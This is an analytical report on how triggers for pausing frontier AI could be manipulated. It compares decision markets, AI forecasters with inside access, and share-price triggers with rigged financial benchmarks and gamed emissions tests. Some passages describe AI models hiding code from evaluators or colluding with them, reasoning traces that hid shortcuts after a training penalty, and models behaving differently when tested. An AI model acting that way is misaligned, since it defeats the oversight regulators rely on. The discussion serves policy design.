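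### Selling shares to stop a project

A speculator who knows nothing about a company can also profit if its managers learn from the share price. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, $1 billion in other assets, and a project that is equally likely to gain $300 million or lose $100 million. The project is worth $100 million on average, so the shares trade at $11.

The speculator borrows shares and sells them, which pushes the price down. The managers suspect that the sellers know something bad about the project and cancel it. The shares are now worth $10. If the speculator sold at an average of $10.60 and buys the shares back at $10, the profit is 60 cents a share.

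Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, prove that this can happen even when everyone is rational and expects some manipulation. It requires a project that isn't too valuable, a very uncertain outcome, or managers who expect to learn a lot from the market. A speculator can't profit in the same way by buying shares. The purchases may lead the company to go ahead with a bad project, but this reduces the value of the speculator's own shares.

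A public trigger would make such an attack easier, because the speculator would only have to push the price past a known threshold, without persuading any managers. The attack would be profitable whenever the required action reduced the value of what the speculator had sold.

### Forecasts that assume no action

The usual way to avoid the circularity is to forecast how likely the disaster is if the government does not act. In the original example, that probability is 20% whether or not the forecast leads to a pause. A market can estimate it through trades that stand only if there is no pause. If there is a pause, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the exchange cancels the trades and refunds the money.

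The refund can let someone trigger a false alarm without losing money. Suppose the true risk without a pause is 4%, and a developer's rival buys contracts until the price reaches 10%. That price triggers the pause, and the rival gets its money back. In an ordinary market, the rival would have lost money on average by moving the price that far.

A developer that wants to prevent a pause has no such protection. If it pushes the price from 20% down to 5%, there is no pause and the contracts count, so it has sold contracts worth 20 cents for 5 cents. Conditional markets are therefore more vulnerable to inflated prices than to suppressed ones. Other traders can profit from stopping a false alarm if they bring the price back below 10%, because their trades then count. But if the manipulator makes the last trade and restores the false alarm, these traders are refunded too and earn nothing.

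Conditional forecasts can mislead even without manipulation. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, with a 36% risk of disaster, and half are safer, with a 4% risk. Traders can't tell them apart, but officials can, and they always pause the dangerous ones. Any model that officials don't pause must be one of the safer ones, so the correct forecast of disaster given no pause is 4%. If officials concluded from this that pauses were unnecessary and stopped ordering them, the average risk would be 20%.

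Cancelled trades are a general problem for decision markets, which people use to choose between actions. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market prices imply a 60% chance for A and 80% for B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert trades honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because trades on A are cancelled. The expert does better by raising A's price to 70% and pushing B's below that. The manager then hires A, the expert is rewarded for improving A's price, and the false bets on B are cancelled.

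An experiment in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) suggests that this may be less of a problem in practice. About 400 people traded online in markets on two urns, each of which held either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. The traders knew the contents, and a computer used their prices to pick the urn more likely to yield a black ball. When the computer always chose the urn with the higher price, people trading alone gave the wrong urn the higher price in 21.8% of cases. When it drew from both urns, so that nobody had a reason to manipulate the prices, they gave the wrong urn the higher price in 17.4% of cases. In a second experiment, in which people traded in pairs, the researchers found no manipulation.

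The second experiment was too small to show that manipulation had disappeared. In situations where traders could profit by lying, the rule of always following the higher price had raised lone traders' pricing errors by 5.7 points. For pairs, the estimate was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, which is still consistent with an effect as large as the one for lone traders. The participants also earned only about $2.50 each and didn't care which urn the computer chose, unlike a developer whose product is at stake.

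### Leaving the decision partly to chance

Theorists' fix for the cancelled trades is for the decision-maker to leave a small chance of taking each action regardless of the prices, and to divide the payoffs by that chance. If the government has a 5% chance of ignoring the trigger, it multiplies the gains and losses on the no-pause contracts by 20. A trader's expected gain or loss is then the same as in an ordinary market (0.05 × 20 = 1), including the loss from a false alarm. Chen and colleagues prove that unless every action has some chance of being taken, no decision market can always reward honest forecasts, even from traders who think only about their current trade.

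This is easy to accept when a wrong choice does little harm. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific results would hold up if someone repeated the studies. The organisers can't repeat every study, so one simple rule would be to give each a 5% chance of being repeated and scale up the payoffs on those they choose.

If the forecast concerned a catastrophe, the lottery would sometimes require the government to let a dangerous project continue. If the government ignored the trigger 1% of the time, the risk in the original example would rise from 2% to 2.18%. For a disaster that kills a million people, this means 1,800 more deaths on average. Reducing the chance of ignoring the trigger to 0.01% would lower that figure to 18, but it would also multiply the payoffs by 10,000. A market whose organiser could normally lose $1 million might then lose $10 billion. Traders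 would also have to believe that the government would follow the lottery's result. If they expected ministers to order the pause anyway, a trader could again raise a false alarm without losing money.

The urn experiment also tested a partly random rule. Prices were about as misleading as before, but the computer chose the wrong urn in 40.2% of cases instead of 21.8%. That rule was very random, though. A rule that ignored the prices one time in a hundred would have added far fewer mistakes.

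*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery by assuming that the decision-maker has independent information as good as the forecasters'. This is a demanding assumption for an agency that consults a market because it knows too little. Chen and colleagues also assume that traders have no outside interest in the decision. Correct payoffs only ensure that lying costs traders money, and a developer facing a $200 million trigger might be willing to pay. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

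### Abaluck's AI forecasters

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or an outside body build several AI forecasting systems, or evaluators, on top of frontier models. The evaluators could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer.

Each evaluator would independently forecast the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer kept to its current plans. If the probability crossed a threshold, the most natural response would be to pause further frontier development, allowing time for an extensive audit. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

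Abaluck argues that triggers based on demonstrated capabilities, such as Karnofsky's, may fire only after a dangerous change has happened. The aim is to set speed limits for AI rather than ban its development, and Abaluck cites Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) on this point.

Every forecast would be as precise as a prediction market contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI makes GPT-7 generally available to software developers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The event being forecast is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029, and in which access to GPT-7 was a substantial cause. Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold to later work, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

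#### Evidence on accuracy

Abaluck's evidence comes from Brier scores (average squared error, so lower is better) on ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. The best models of 2025 and 2026 were more accurate than those of 2024, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The newer models were about as accurate as the median participant from the public but less accurate than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions.

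People answered only the questions from July 2024, so the comparison with them is indirect. Abaluck connected the two periods through GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores differed by a steady 0.015 while both were taking the test. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the gap would have been the same in 2024. Inside information, which none of the models had, might make the evaluators more accurate than these results suggest. Until models match superforecasters, Abaluck would add the superforecasters' less frequent predictions.

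#### Concealment and collusion

Developers might hide information to avoid a pause. Abaluck would have auditors check that the evaluators receive complete records, and would punish wilful concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or release frontier models, and criminal charges. These penalties could harm a developer far more than New York's $1 million fine, so they would deter concealment much more strongly.

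AI models might also hide code from the evaluators or offer them something in return for a misleading forecast. To make collusion harder, Abaluck would use evaluators of different origins, keep their identities secret from developers, and respond harshly to any communication between evaluators and the models they assess. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code, and wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts.

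To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on secure computers without outbound network access and produce only probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators. This would also prevent the public from checking the reasoning behind a decision on whether to order a pause.

#### Remaining weaknesses

The forecasts avoid the simplest form of circularity because they assume that development continues, but they can still be circular if evaluators expect a later pause. The GPT-7 example doesn't specify what regulators do in the year after the release. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody ever intervenes, but the evaluators expect a later pause to prevent three-quarters of it. They would correctly forecast 5%, and a 10% trigger would not activate. The condition should therefore also rule out later pauses.

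The evaluators place no bets, so there are none to refund after a false alarm. But if a forecast leads to a pause, nobody can test it without resuming development. An evaluator that always gave a 15% risk would therefore stop every project without being proved wrong, and could keep the pause in place indefinitely.

People could also influence the evaluators without hiding anything from them. Abaluck wants the evaluators to consider public prediction market prices, which can be cheap to move. Researchers who learn that worried notes lead to pauses might write more cheerful ones or discuss their worries in person. Dragan and Popa described a similar change in a Google model, whose written reasoning contained fewer mentions of shortcuts after a training penalty was accidentally applied to it. Keeping the evaluators' identities secret may not help much, since few companies make frontier models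 and a developer could test how each model reacts to similar notes.

The method of combining forecasts also matters. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of several risks. If the true level of each of five risks is 5%, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest forecast will average about 7.3%. The same effect helps a company that tests 27 variants of a model and publishes the best score.

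A more basic difficulty is that disasters are rare. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the first is right and 60% if the second is, so ten such years would favour the first by only 1.5 to 1. Errors of this size also barely change the Brier score. An evaluator that reports zero when the true risk is 5% adds 0.0025 to its average score, a sixth of the gap between the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

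Abaluck proposes testing the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. The evaluators could also predict how much a new model will speed up AI training. In one exercise, Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person.

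Such tests could expose a bad evaluator and would show whether inside access improves forecasts. They are weaker evidence of how well an evaluator can forecast catastrophes. An evaluator can predict release dates well because it has read the company's schedule, but it can't look up in the developer's files whether someone will use the model to kill a million people. Developers also control some of the test events and could postpone a release to spoil a strict evaluator's record.

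### Share prices as triggers

A rule could also use Anthropic's share price, since the company went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The market for a large company's shares is much bigger than any prediction market on AI, so moving the price would cost far more. But the price reflects expected profits, which a dangerous new capability might raise.

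Suppose the government promised to order a pause if the shares reached $150, and a breakthrough made them worth $180 without a pause and $110 with one. A price of $180 would trigger a pause, so the shares should trade at $110. But at $110 there would be no pause, so they should trade at $180.

A trigger that fired when the price fell would have the opposite problem. Suppose the threshold is $60, and bad news makes the shares worth $70 without a pause and $50 with one. Either price would be consistent, since $70 wouldn't trigger a pause and $50 would, as with the bank whose share could be worth $6 or $4. A speculator could sell borrowed shares at an average of $65, push the price below $60, and buy them back at $50 once the pause began. The speculator would make a profit, unlike someone who pays to distort a prediction market, and a rival developer might profit too.

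An official who used judgement might do better than a fixed threshold. Bond and colleagues show that when an intervention lowers the value of a security, a lower price always means the company's underlying condition is worse, so even a poorly informed official can learn from the price. But their model has no manipulators, and it assumes the official wants to intervene when the company is doing badly. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities may need to intervene when the company is doing well.

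Share prices are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. If a disaster would bankrupt a company, a rise of 5 percentage points in the probability of that disaster should lower the share price by about 5%, but ordinary news about costs or customers can lower it just as much. And because shareholders can lose only what they invested, a disaster that killed a million people would affect the price no more than any other event that bankrupted the company.

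## Rigged benchmarks and settlement prices in finance

In the fight over Venezuela's bonds, each side knew that the other was trying to move the price. More often, one side of a financial contract secretly influences the number that determines what the other side owes. Regulators, courts and researchers have closely examined four such cases, and each involves a weakness that at least one AI indicator also has.

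### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders and traders used it to calculate payments on products worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, including mortgages and pensions, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025).

Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow if it asked other banks for offers just before 11 a.m. The question, quoted in Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court Quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR Convictions*, was hypothetical, so a bank could answer without having borrowed anything. The panels ranged from 18 banks for the US dollar to six for the Danish krone, according to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013).

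The dollar LIBOR calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest of 18 submissions and averaged the other ten. Suppose the submissions run from 3.00% to 3.17% in steps of one basis point (0.01 percentage points). LIBOR is then 3.085%. If the bank at 3.04% submits 3.50% instead, the calculation drops its submission, but the bank at 3.14% moves into the middle ten and LIBOR rises to 3.095%. A plain average of all 18 would have risen by about 2.6 basis points, so trimming removes more than half of the distortion but not all of it.

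Traders didn't need anything so crude. A bank in the middle ten that shifted its submission by 2.5 basis points without leaving that group moved LIBOR by 0.25. For a trader with $10 billion of contracts tied to the three-month rate, that was worth

$10 billion × 0.000025 × 0.25 years = $62,500.

Traders therefore asked the colleagues who made the submissions for a slightly higher or lower figure, depending on what the traders owned that day. They sometimes contacted submitters at other banks too.

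During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted rates that were too low because a bank that admitted to paying more to borrow than its rivals looked as if it might fail. Trimming does little against this because it removes only outliers. If all 18 banks take 20 basis points off their rates, the trimmed average falls by the full 20.

In the spring of 2008, the Wall Street Journal reported that some banks' Libor submissions looked too low given the cost of insuring their debt. Around the same time, a Barclays employee told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not posting an honest rate. Barclays did not settle until June 2012, for about $450 million. UBS agreed to pay $1.5 billion that December and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015. Fines across the industry came to roughly $9 billion.

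### A range of honest answers

The criminal cases went less well for prosecutors. Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, received a 14-year sentence in 2015, which an appeal cut to 11. He admitted asking submitters for rates that would help his trading, but said he had wanted them to choose only from the range they could honestly give. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission could not be honest if commercial advantage had played any part in it.

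The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that in July 2025. According to its summary of *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and a submission was false only if it wasn't the submitter's real opinion. Whether it was had to be decided by the jury. The court quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over the equivalent euro rate, although it saw "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

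The Serious Fraud Office said it would not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). Its investigation had produced nine convictions in all, and in December 2025 Mishcon de Reya thought five of them, besides those of Hayes and Palombo, might be unsafe. An American appeals court had reversed the convictions of two other traders in 2022.

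Developers' estimates of their own models' abilities have the same weakness. A company whose result is as close to the threshold as Anthropic's acceleration figure could choose the lowest defensible number, as Hayes said he did. Under the court's reasoning, the company's motive alone would not make that number false. A regulator would need evidence, perhaps an internal message, that the company believed a different number.

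A developer's estimate is easier to manipulate than LIBOR was, because it is not averaged with estimates from rivals. But the incentive arises less often, since a LIBOR trader could profit from a tiny shift on any day, while a developer gains from one only when its model is close to the threshold.

### Replacing opinions with transactions

The British government commissioned the Wheatley Review, which published a ten-point plan in September 2012. The plan called for taking LIBOR away from the British Bankers' Association, the trade body that ran it, and requiring banks to support their submissions with evidence of relevant transactions (Wheatley Review, *Independent review into LIBOR published*). The government accepted every recommendation and moved to make manipulating LIBOR a crime.

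Banks had little evidence to support their LIBOR submissions because, after the crisis, they made few unsecured loans to each other for three months or longer. Submitters still had to rely heavily on judgement. Regulators eventually gave up on repairing LIBOR, and the last panel, for the dollar, closed in June 2023.

The American replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), comes from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Each day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York takes the median rate, weighted by the size of the loans. To distort it, someone would have to make real loans at bad rates on an enormous scale, because the market handles more than a trillion dollars a day.

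SOFR also differs from LIBOR in what it measures. LIBOR was partly meant to show the health of banks, but SOFR is a poor measure of it because lenders who hold government bonds as security hardly care whether the borrower fails. Training compute involves the same trade-off, since it is a physical quantity but only an imperfect proxy for capability. There are no equivalent transactions to count for the most important question, which is whether a model would help a novice build a weapon.

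### The 4 p.m. currency fix

Currencies trade around the clock, but an investment fund needs a single exchange rate to value its foreign shares each day. Most funds used the WM/Reuters rate for 4 p.m. in London. For the main currencies, a computer sampled trades every second from 30 seconds before the hour to 30 seconds after and took the median, without weighting trades by size.

A fund would order its bank to buy euros "at the fix", whatever the rate turned out to be. The bank knew the order in advance and had to obtain the euros itself. Suppose it bought the €500 million it had to deliver shortly before and during the window, at an average of $1.3000. If its own buying helped push the median to $1.3004, the fund paid that rate and the bank made $200,000.

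Some of that is unavoidable, since a bank that has promised to deliver euros must buy them at some point, and buying raises the price. But traders at rival banks went further by telling each other about their clients' orders in private chat rooms, one of which they called "The Cartel". When most of the orders were in the same direction, they could pass them to one trader, who then had a larger volume with which to move the price, and keep anyone trading in the opposite direction from offsetting those trades.

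Bloomberg News reported the practice in June 2013 after talking to traders. British, American and Swiss regulators fined six banks about $4.3 billion in November 2014. In May 2015, four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate currency prices, and banks agreed to pay more than $5 billion in further penalties. As with LIBOR, individuals were harder to convict. A New York jury acquitted three members of The Cartel in 2018.

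In February 2015 the operator kept the fix but extended its window from one minute to five, as the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, had recommended. To control the median outright, a trader now has to distort the price for more than 150 seconds instead of 30, while anyone who notices can trade against them.

The closest AI equivalent is a prediction market contract that depends on a leaderboard score at noon on a particular day. A price trigger that used one day's closing price would have the same problem. Measuring over a longer window helps only if the distortion costs money to maintain. A currency trader has to keep buying, but a developer can keep running a capability test with a poor harness for a month at no extra cost. The traders also abused advance knowledge of other people's orders, which has no obvious counterpart for developers.

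### The VIX settlement

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the American stock market to fluctuate over the next 30 days. The exchange company Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. An option to sell at 1,400, for example, pays out only if the S&P 500 falls below 1,400. Traders can also buy futures and options on the VIX, and these usually settle one morning a month at a value Cboe computes from a special opening auction of S&P 500 options.

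The VIX calculation weights each option's price in proportion to 1/K², where K is the index level at which the option starts to pay. In April 2018, with the S&P 500 at about 2,690, a one-cent rise in the price of an option at 1,400 affected the calculation (2,690/1,400)² ≈ 3.7 times as much as the same rise at 2,690, assuming equal spacing between options. Few people trade options so far from the index level, so a modest order can move their prices a lot. Cboe also excludes options beyond the point where traders stop bidding, so a bid for a nearly worthless option can bring others into the calculation.

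Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, examined trading around VIX settlements from 2008 onwards. They found that volume jumped at settlement only in the options that count towards the VIX, and jumped more in those with a larger or more abrupt influence on it. They then tested whether hedging or coordinated trading for innocent reasons could explain this. They compared options to buy with options to sell, looked at how many contracts were outstanding, and checked a similar European index that settles by a different method. The results were all consistent with manipulation, and none fitted the innocent explanations.

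Bloomberg's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reported Cboe's own innocent explanation. Traders who want to keep the same exposure when their VIX futures expire can buy S&P 500 options in the proportions used in the VIX formula.

The dispute intensified after the settlement of April 18, 2018. One participant tried to buy about 212,000 options, and five others another 20,000, while sellers offered only 118,000, according to a copy of Cboe's customer letter in Saltynuts' forum thread *VIX manipulation* (2018). The settlement value was more than 12% above the value Cboe calculated seconds later. Bloomberg's *Does the VIX Need Fixing?* (2018), by one of the paper's authors, put the resulting distortion at more than $200 million. The largest buyer paid 40 cents for the option with a strike price of 1,400, three or four times its price minutes before and after.

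Cboe replied that the order matched the weights in the VIX formula and that the paper rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how VIX contracts trade and settle. Its president blamed a shortage of traders in the auction (Bloomberg's *VIX Quirk Caused by Liquidity Shortage, Not Rigging, Cboe Says* (2018)). The author answered that buying in those proportions is also the cheapest way to move the index.

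Both can be right about the order. Suppose a trader holds N VIX contracts and buys q matching bundles of options in the auction, and each bundle raises the settlement price by λ. The contracts gain λqN, and the trader overpays λq on each of q bundles. The net gain is

λq(N − q).

A trader who is only replacing expiring futures buys as many bundles as they have contracts, so N = q and the net gain is zero. That trader can ignore a high price, which would explain the 40 cents. A manipulator has many more contracts than bundles. With 100,000 contracts and 10,000 bundles, the contracts gain ten times what the options lose. The two traders' orders look the same in the auction and can be distinguished only by each trader's VIX position. Cboe didn't publish those positions, even under anonymous labels, although the author had suggested it could.

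Manuel Leininger's 2024 thesis at the University of Konstanz had better data than earlier research, using Cboe records that separate types of investor. According to Harbourfront Technologies' *VIX Manipulation* (2024), the thesis found that hedge funds and money managers moved auction prices in their own favour, and that changes in their positions the day before predicted the direction of the price moves. From June 2011 to August 2018, the settlement errors distorted the market by $4.7 billion, while these investors gained $91 million. If that is right, they made about $1 for every $52 of distortion. Some of them surely lost money, so others may have made much more.

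This makes manipulation more likely, but no court has established it. A federal judge dismissed investors' claims that Cboe had knowingly allowed manipulation, but accepted that the exchange may have designed a process with vulnerable features (Courthouse News' *Judge Tosses Claims of Wall Street ‘Fear Index’ Manipulation*). Cboe kept the auction but let more dealers submit quotes electronically from the end of April 2018. It also revised its opening and settlement procedures (Cboe's *Modified HOSS Opening Procedures and Special Opening Quotation and Settlement Methodology*, 2018).

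A trigger that used today's thin AI prediction markets would have the same flaw as the VIX settlement, and manipulation would be harder to detect. A manipulated VIX settlement can look wrong within seconds, because the ordinary index returns to its normal level, but nobody knows the right price for a contract on a disaster in 2030. An investigator can also look for a VIX manipulator's other position on an exchange, whereas a developer's stake in avoiding a trigger wouldn't appear in any trading record.

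### A default made to order

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. A committee of traders and investors, under rules written by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), decides whether a default has happened. An auction of the company's bonds then sets the payout. The lower the price of the cheapest eligible bond, the more the seller owes.

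GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, bought $333 million of this protection on the American housebuilder Hovnanian, expecting a default in 2017, but Hovnanian refinanced its debt and the swaps lost their value. K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) reports that in December 2017 GSO agreed to lend Hovnanian money at 5%, when the company's new eight-year bonds were to pay 13.5%. In return, a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's 8% bonds, and Hovnanian would skip the interest on them.

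Half a year's interest on those bonds is $1.04 million, just over the $1 million that a missed payment must exceed to count under standard swap contracts. Mondaq's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events Hovnanian Enterprises* notes that this threshold is low enough for a missed payment to trigger the swaps without putting the company's other debts in default. Hovnanian owed the interest to its own subsidiary, so no outside lender lost money.

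The missed payment alone might have earned GSO almost nothing, because Hovnanian's other bonds traded at or above their face value. The deal therefore included a new 22-year bond that paid only 5% interest, which some observers expected to trade at 50 cents on the dollar. At that price, the protection would pay $333 million × (1 − 0.5) = $166.5 million.

Hovnanian disclosed the planned default in its public filings but apparently did not disclose GSO's swaps. Solus, a hedge fund that had sold protection, sued. A judge declined to block the refinancing in January 2018, and Hovnanian skipped the interest payment on May 1. The case settled on May 30, within the grace period. GSO let Hovnanian pay the interest after all, so the swaps never paid out, and Hovnanian kept its cheap financing.

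It isn't clear that any of this was illegal. CFTC staff warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such deals "may constitute market manipulation". *Engineered Credit Default Swaps* (Fletcher, 2019) argues that the deals probably broke no existing law, because nobody lied and the parties usually disclosed what they had to. GSO had earlier done similar deals with the gambling company Codere and the paper maker Norske Skog, but IFR's *Investors cry foul over Blackstone's CDS fraud* points out that both companies were already in some distress.

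ISDA changed the contract through its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, so that a missed payment counts as a credit event only if it results from, or causes, a deterioration in the company's finances. Warning signs include a deal whose essential purpose is to make swaps pay out, a company that had enough cash, a missed payment only to affiliates, and a new bond likely to be the cheapest in the auction. No single sign is decisive. ISDA also reduced the payout a buyer can obtain with certain bonds issued at a deep discount. The changes took effect in January 2020, by which time more than 1,300 firms had agreed to apply them to their existing contracts, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020).

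Mondaq's *ISDA's CDS Consultation* (2019) warned that the new rule would make the committee's decisions more subjective. ISDA (2019) saw a benefit in the uncertainty, since a trader who isn't sure that a default will count has less reason to arrange one. But the uncertainty would have to be considerable to deter a trader, because even a one-in-ten chance of $166.5 million is worth about $17 million on average.

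Fletcher considered the fix too narrow because traders can also make payouts on swaps less likely, for example when a seller of protection helps a company avoid default. AI developers are more likely to resemble these sellers than GSO, because they usually want to avoid setting off a trigger. A developer that published its synthetic training data to get below the EU's compute threshold would change its legal position without changing its model, much as Hovnanian planned to default without being short of money. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold serves roughly the same purpose as ISDA's new test.

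The two cases differ in who is likely to complain. Solus stood to lose money and went to court within weeks. If a developer avoids a safety trigger, the harm is a slightly higher risk spread over the whole public, so no single victim has as strong a reason to sue.

### What the cases share

| Case | Inputs from interested parties | Narrow window | Contracts much larger than what sets their value |
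|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | Yes, banks' own estimates | Just before 11 a.m. | Yes, few actual loans behind the rate |
| Currency fix | No, actual trades | One minute | Partly, since the currency market is itself huge |
| VIX | No, actual trades | One auction | Yes, thinly traded options |
| Hovnanian swaps | Yes, the company chose whether to pay | No | Yes, $1.04 million of interest against $333 million of swaps |

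Benchmarks based on actual trades instead of estimates can still be manipulated, as the currency fix was and the VIX probably was. A trade is harder to fake than an estimate, but someone with a large enough stake elsewhere will make a real trade at a bad price. Zhang (2019) studies this problem in contracts whose payments depend on a price benchmark. Banks manipulated the currency fix by concentrating their trading in a single minute, even though the currency market is one of the largest in the world.

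The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks in July 2013, in response to the rigging of LIBOR. The principles are voluntary, although IOSCO asked benchmark administrators to disclose within a year how far they complied. Under the principles, a benchmark should be based on an active market with real transactions between independent parties. The administrator may use expert judgement, but should publish its method, decide in advance which kinds of data take priority, and explain briefly how it reached each figure. It should also manage conflicts of interest, submit to audits, keep records for five years, and have a procedure for staff and outsiders to report misconduct. Firms that submit data to it should follow a code of conduct.

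Most AI indicators would do poorly against this list. Anthropic's measure of its own acceleration has an obvious conflict of interest, and redactions weakened METR's review, the nearest thing to an audit. OpenAI doesn't rank its kinds of evidence in advance. The EU's compute count comes closest to meeting the list, with a published method and documented assumptions, though each developer still does its own counting.

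Applying the principles in full would not be enough to protect a capability threshold from manipulation. They rely on an administrator being able either to observe a market of independent buyers and sellers or to retire the benchmark. Regulators could retire LIBOR because borrowers only needed some reasonable interest rate. A safety trigger has to measure one particular danger, and there may be no other measure of that danger that is harder to manipulate.

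## Gamed tests and official statistics

Governments also tie rules to emissions tests, air-quality readings and other official figures. People have often manipulated these figures for years, until someone compared them with figures the manipulators didn't control.

### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators test a new car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from clues such as the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs. Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of them in the United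 States since 2008, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

The EPA's own checks on cars already in use had found nothing. The evidence came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, which paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they drove the cars over five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers. The report didn't name the models, but later slides from West Virginia University (2019) did.

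| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | No roller test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

The limit is roughly 0.043 grams per kilometre, so the Jetta emitted 30 to 70 times as much on the road as on the rollers. The engineers had checked the cars for faults and started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. The BMW's results suggest that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving, but also that a high reading on a steep road doesn't prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars and didn't accuse anyone of fraud.

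The project received only about $69,000. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) dates the first contact about it to November 2012. The report came out in May 2014, and the EPA formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015, about seven years after the cars first went on sale. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for much of the 16 months between the report and the accusation, and admitted the deception only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

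Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that the EPA then added checks for such software to its own testing. In Europe, a working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process, according to ICCT (2014). The road tests became binding for new models in September 2017, although cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The change seems to have worked, since diesels approved under the new rules generally emit much less NOx on the road than earlier ones.

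An AI model that can tell when someone is testing it could behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody had programmed it to. Comparing its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use would catch some of this. But ordinary use offers few safe chances to see whether a model would help build a weapon, so dangerous capabilities may have no equivalent of the road tests that revealed the cars' real emissions.

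### Blue-sky days

China's central government used to grade cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below 100. City governments measured the pollution themselves. A city earned no points for air quality if fewer than 30% of its days qualified and the full 20 points if more than 85% did. Between those limits, each extra day added about 0.1 points. The grades could affect officials' promotions.

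*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) uses confidential daily pollution readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. It concentrates on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which accounted for about three-quarters of failed days. A day failed once PM10 reached about 150 micrograms per cubic metre.

Bunching below that line would not have been enough to prove manipulation, because a city might have reduced pollution to meet its target by closing factories or requiring cleaner fuel. But wind and traffic also affect the reading, and no city can control them well enough to land at 149 rather than 151. Real reductions should therefore produce a hump in the distribution of readings that slopes smoothly across the line, whereas changing 151 to 149 on paper produces a sudden drop at the line.

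Ghanem and Zhang looked for such a drop using a test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. The test fits one smooth curve to the readings below the line and another to those above, then compares the heights of the two curves at the line. If the curves imply 40 days per unit of pollution just below the line and 20 just above, the difference in logarithms is ln(20/40), or −0.69. The test then checks whether a difference that large could plausibly be due to chance.

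The test has to use the raw readings because the index itself can create a gap at 100. For sulphur dioxide, each index point above 100 covers about three times as wide a range of pollution as each point below. Even without manipulation, there would therefore be about three times as many days per index point just above 100 as just below it, which could hide manipulation that moves days from above 100 to below. An AI trigger that used a composite score with uneven steps would have the same problem.

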